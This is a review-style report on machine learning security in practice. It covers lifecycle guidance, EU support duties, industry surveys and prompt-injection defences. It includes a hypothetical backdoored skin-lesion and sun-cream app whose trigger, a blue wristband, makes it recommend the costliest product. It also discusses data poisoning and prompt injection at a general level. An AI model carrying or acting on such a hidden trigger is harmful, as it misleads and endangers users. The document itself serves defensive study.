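- **Inconsistent libraries** (2 papers). Different parts of a system use different versions, so one patch doesn't fix them all.
- **Incompatible versions** (4 papers). A model made with an old framework may need extensive repairs before newer software can run it.
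- **Several programming languages** (7 papers). Each language needs its own updates, and problems can arise where they meet.

Each kind appears in between 3 and 12 per cent of the papers. The review counted papers and did not examine systems in use, so these figures don't measure how often companies miss patches. The search also required terms such as "technical debt", "anti-patterns" or "smell", so it would have missed a study of unpatched AI servers if the study used none of them. Tukur and colleagues warn that the less common debts may be serious and that researchers have studied them too little.

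Incompatible versions are most worrying for a product with a long life. If a framework's developers fix a flaw only in the newest release, and that release can't open an old model, the company has to convert the model before it can install the patch. Each release the company skips may add another change to deal with, and the engineers who understood the original model may have left by the time the company tries to convert it.

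### The skin-lesion app in its sixth year

Suppose the company releases both apps in January 2028 and promises support until January 2033. The stranger abandons the base model in 2029, and the volunteers who maintain the compiler stop work in 2031. In June 2033 the company learns that a shop is giving its customers blue wristbands. The colour activates the old backdoor and makes the sun-cream app recommend the most expensive product.

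Whether the company must repair the sun-cream app depends on whether five years was an honest estimate. If its plans from 2028 show that it expected people to use the app for eight years, it should have promised about eight years of support. An authority could check this, because the manufacturer has to record the information behind its choice and keep that record for at least ten years. When the company set the period in 2028, it could consider how long others would support the main components, but the period didn't get shorter when those components were abandoned in 2029 and 2031.

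If support should have continued, the company has to repair a model whose base and compiler nobody maintains. It could fine-tune the old model and compile it with an archived copy of the compiler, which would work on existing phones but leave any compiler flaws unrepaired. Or it could move to a new base model and a new compiler. If these didn't support phones from 2028, the company would need the first repair as well. If it could do neither, it might have to withdraw the app.

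If support properly ended in January 2033, the company doesn't have to repair the app but probably still has to report the attack. The European Union limits the duty to fix vulnerabilities to the support period, but not the duty to report those that attackers are exploiting. The company would then have 24 hours to send an early warning and would have to tell users about a flaw it didn't intend to fix, which would at least let them stop using the app.

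The lesion app contains the same backdoor, and a wrong answer from it could lead to someone's death. As a medical device, however, it has no five-year legal minimum support period. European device rules require the manufacturer to monitor a device throughout its lifetime, but the manufacturer states how long that is. The rules are stricter in other ways, and usually require an independent body to assess diagnostic software before it goes on sale. A company that had stated a lifetime of ten years would still have to investigate the backdoor in 2033 and correct it or withdraw the app.

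The company might also have closed by then. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer comply must tell the authorities before it closes and, as far as possible, its users. The Act's list of manufacturers' duties doesn't require it to give its weights, photographs or signing keys to a successor. Without the keys, another firm couldn't send a trusted update to existing phones. Both apps would keep running with the backdoor in place unless the company had built in an expiry date, in which case they would stop classifying photographs.

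## How far has the field come in practice?

Unlike the imaginary lesion company, real organisations have deadlines and other uses for their money, so they may not be able to follow all the advice they get. Researchers have mostly studied what these organisations do by asking them.

### What companies said in 2020 and 2022

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, who was sometimes the same person. These organisations should have been among the most likely to protect their models at the time, because 18 had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

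Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 25 of 28, which doesn't match the paper's table.) All 28 said AI security was important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

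Kumar and colleagues also showed each organisation a list of attacks and asked which would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. None chose an attack on the supply chain or on the software a model depends on, although malicious model files and flawed serving software later caused much of the security trouble. Many analysts assumed that popular libraries such as PyTorch and Keras had already been tested against attacks, because large companies published them.

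Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed more people about their own experience. Their anonymous 32-question survey drew 139 responses from at least 26 countries. They recruited through their own contacts and online communities and did not pay participants, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared about the subject. Even so, only 35 per cent said they knew about security and 29 per cent about attacks on machine learning, compared with 82 per cent who said they knew about machine learning.

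In the questionnaire, 24 participants (17 per cent) said that someone had circumvented their AI system. Nine of them gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as strangers using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five, or 3.6 per cent of the whole sample, described something that had gone wrong with the machine learning. Two of those five described driverless cars misreading images, and they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

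In the most detailed case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data feared that automation threatened them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. This poisoning attack needed no mathematics, which fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers use the easiest method available.

Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to name the most pressing security challenge in their daily work. They counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Later they described several attacks and asked how relevant each was. One, which was made up, supposedly used a pattern in the training data to delete the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

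In the survey, companies that had experienced a circumvention, or expected one soon, had more protective measures. So did companies that had been running models for longer, while company size made no measurable difference. Companies may act only after an attack, but those that monitor their models closely are also more likely to notice one, and the survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

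### What had changed by 2026

The newer studies asked different questions of different people, so we can't say what the figure of 22 in 25 would be today. They do show that people now have other worries. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry. Participants mentioned interference with development pipelines and malware hidden in data, which are supply-chain attacks of the kind nobody chose in 2020. Three of the 15 thought that existing security measures protected at least part of their AI. Another said that the current ISO standard doesn't address threats specific to AI. That participant couldn't be sure that suppliers' systems were secure, and so couldn't reassure clients.

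Prompt injection was not on the 2020 list of attacks. For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods of threat modelling for products that contain generative AI. They named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable threats the methods had identified. All three methods scored worst on socio-technical threats, which arise from how people and organisations use a system. The practitioners also asked for templates, checklists and short training sessions. Several published frameworks are explicitly not meant as checklists, so their intended users may want something their writers have tried to avoid.

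Awareness can also lead to misplaced trust. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They rated how comfortable they would feel running four short programs that load a model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. Within each pair, only a security setting differed, and it clearly affected how secure people thought the program was. But attackers had ways around the safe setting in both libraries, as earlier sections described.

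Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. This agrees with common sense, but the evidence is very weak. They surveyed 12 people, some recruited at a conference in 2023, and ran six statistical tests. The usual correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither of the two security results (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would meet.

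Piao and colleagues read AI companies' public policies and found that many of the companies had no channel for reporting flaws. This is better evidence than a survey of opinions because it doesn't depend on who chose to respond.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft listed 12 things that security teams had for ordinary software but lacked for machine learning. Some of these gaps have since narrowed. One was a shared catalogue of attacks, and NIST now publishes a taxonomy. Another was a way to number and score flaws, which the CVE Program has partly worked out. Repairing a model after an attack is still slow and unreliable. Testing tools have changed less than one might expect. In 2020 the Microsoft group named CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, two free collections of attacks that developers can run against their own models. Zhang and colleagues used the same two to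 test their pedestrian detector in 2026.

### What developers write down

A company that downloads a model usually has only the publisher's description to rely on. The best-known format for these descriptions is the model card, which has nine sections on topics such as intended use, training data and ethical considerations. Appel (2025) reviewed the research on these descriptions in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that neither model cards nor the equivalent format for datasets has a section on security.

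Many publishers leave existing sections of the model card blank. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues (2024), which analysed 32,111 model cards. Fewer than half of the models they studied had a card. Publishers often completed the section on training, but fewer than 20 per cent of the cards covered risks and limitations.

Appel proposes a tenth section covering how attractive the model is to attackers, where its data came from, what defences the developer applied, how the developer limits attempts to steal the model or extract its training data, and what security tests the model has undergone. For datasets, she would add questions such as whether anyone has successfully attacked the data and whether there will be security updates.

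If the stranger had filled in such a section honestly, the lesion company would have learned whether anyone had inspected the base model for backdoors. It still wouldn't have learned which compiler or quantisation program the stranger had used, or when support would end, because the proposed section doesn't cover those details.

Appel acknowledges that a public list of defences may help an attacker plan around them, and that the person who writes the card may not know the answers. Lengthening the form also won't help with publishers who already ignore it. She hasn't tested whether the new section would make models safer, but she suggests an experiment in which an organisation would require it for some of its staff. Testers would then attack the systems built with and without it and compare the success rates.

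### What universities teach

Software engineers usually have to connect a model to a product and keep it running, even if someone else trained it. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) asked whether degree courses prepare engineers for this work. They compared a list of relevant topics with the required courses at five universities on four continents, then surveyed people who teach software engineering. They received 48 responses between July and September 2025 and kept 36, each from a different university.

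Most of the instructors thought students should learn to monitor and debug a model in use, but fewer than a quarter said their own courses covered this properly. The same was true of qualities specific to machine learning, such as robustness and fairness. More of them, between a quarter and a half, said they covered managing a model's life cycle through retraining, updates and versioning.

Machine learning compilers were among the few topics that courses seldom covered and most instructors didn't ask for. Kahani and Jaskolka count "not sure" as a lack of support, so some of these instructors may not have known enough about compilers to judge. Either way, most new engineers will probably start work without having heard that a compiler can change a model's answers.

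None of the survey's 61 topics covers how to secure a machine learning system. One topic is the use of machine learning to secure other software, which instructors wanted but few courses taught. Three of the five universities require a course with security in its title, so their students do learn the general principles, but the survey did not cover whether those courses mention poisoned data or prompt injection.

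The instructors said that few colleagues know both subjects, that degree programmes are already full and that changing a course can take years. They volunteered for the survey through a link on social media, so they are probably keener on machine learning than most of their colleagues. Short exercises may be easier to add than whole courses. Kakkad and colleagues built two puzzles in which students attack a system by poisoning its training data, and students at Carnegie Mellon University found them engaging. The study measured the students' interest but didn't check whether they went on to build safer systems at work.

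### What incident counts can tell us

Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks, so we can't use one to judge whether practice is improving. Companies have little reason to publicise an attack, and they can't report one they didn't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues found only a handful of relevant reports in the database they searched. Grosse and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for incidents that the press never covers, and found five.

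Public repositories are easier to examine because anyone can download the files. Even so, the count of malicious models on Hugging Face given earlier leaves out any that researchers missed, and it doesn't measure how many people opened one. A later count could be higher because attackers were more active or because scanners had improved.

Databases of flaws have a different problem, since a flaw can be listed without ever having been used in an attack. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other programs. An attacker could make a component for answering mathematical questions run any code. They also describe mistakes in the build system of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, that could have let an attacker publish malicious releases. Both cases were serious, but neither account shows that a criminal exploited them.

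Prompt injection may be an exception. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response centre calls injection through outside material one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. The centre sees many reports, so its statement is useful, but without a number it can't show whether the problem is growing.

### Does following a lifecycle reduce flaws?

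No published study seems to have compared machine learning teams that followed a security lifecycle with similar teams that didn't. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment on pedestrian detection by Zhang and colleagues, in which a full set of defences usually worked better than parts of the set. When attackers had poisoned 15 per cent of the training labels, the detector missed about 22 per cent of pedestrians with the full set, compared with about 30 per cent with the best partial defence. They also report that quantised versions of their models kept 94 per cent of their resistance to attack, which is encouraging for products that run on small devices.

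A comparison of whole teams would be expensive. Suppose that 20 per cent of products built without a lifecycle have a serious flaw within two years, and that a lifecycle halves this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

teams in each group. Few organisations have 400 machine learning teams, and fewer would tell half of them to skip security work. Appel's plan, in which testers attack both sets of systems, would need fewer teams because the testers could count several flaws in each product instead of waiting for one to appear.

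There is more evidence for ordinary software. Kumar and colleagues cite figures showing that after Microsoft introduced its lifecycle, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent between the 2000 and 2005 versions of its database program SQL Server. They also write that 122 organisations had adopted some form of the lifecycle by 2020. The vulnerability comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier figures for Windows Server and Office, and the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them.

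Still, the falls are large and consistent. They are probably most relevant to the software around a model. Unsafe file loading and missing checks on network messages are familiar mistakes that code review and fuzzing already target, so a team that properly applied the old lifecycle to its serving software would have had a fair chance of catching some of them. There is much less reason to expect a similar fall in poisoned data or adversarial examples, because these don't appear in the code.

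### Four parts at different stages

The four parts of the subject have developed unevenly, and system integration has the most commercial products. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* lists several, including Azure Prompt Shields, which tries to detect injections as they arrive; Llama Guard 3, which classifies a model's inputs and answers; and LLM-Guard, which scans both. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends treating a language model as a "semi-trusted" component, and describes combining defences inside the model with controls in the application as a problem for future research.

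| Part | Known methods | Measured evidence | Tools in use | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle guidance | Detailed tasks for most stages, few for compilers and retirement | One laboratory test of a set of defences; before-and-after figures for ordinary software | Threat-modelling methods, CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 |
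| Integration | Limited permissions, separation of instructions from data, checks on output | Repeated benchmark tests of CaMeL and other defences; demonstrated attacks on real products | Prompt Shields, Llama Guard 3, LLM-Guard, safetensors | The same Act; the EU AI Act for high-risk systems, once those duties take effect |
| Compilers | Differential testing, repeated builds, proofs of some steps | Hundreds of confirmed bugs; backdoors shown only in research | Fuzzers at Google; proof tools still experimental | None specific to compilers |
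| Lifetime support | Archived tools and data, retraining, signed updates, expiry dates | Reviews of technical debt, but no count of models that miss fixes | Version pinning, signatures, bills of materials | At least five years under the Cyber Resilience Act, or the expected time in use if shorter; separate rules for cars and medical devices |

Legal requirements are strictest for lifetime support, where there is the least evidence about what works. Manufacturers will soon have to promise to repair models for years, without any data on how often such repairs succeed. By contrast, engineers have found and fixed hundreds of compiler errors, but no specific rule requires a company to check that its compiled model gives the same answers as the one it tested.

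In system integration, the most popular security tools are not the ones that did best in tests. A detector is easy to add to an existing product, while CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the assistant. Choosing the detector may be reasonable on cost, but it gives companies weaker protection.
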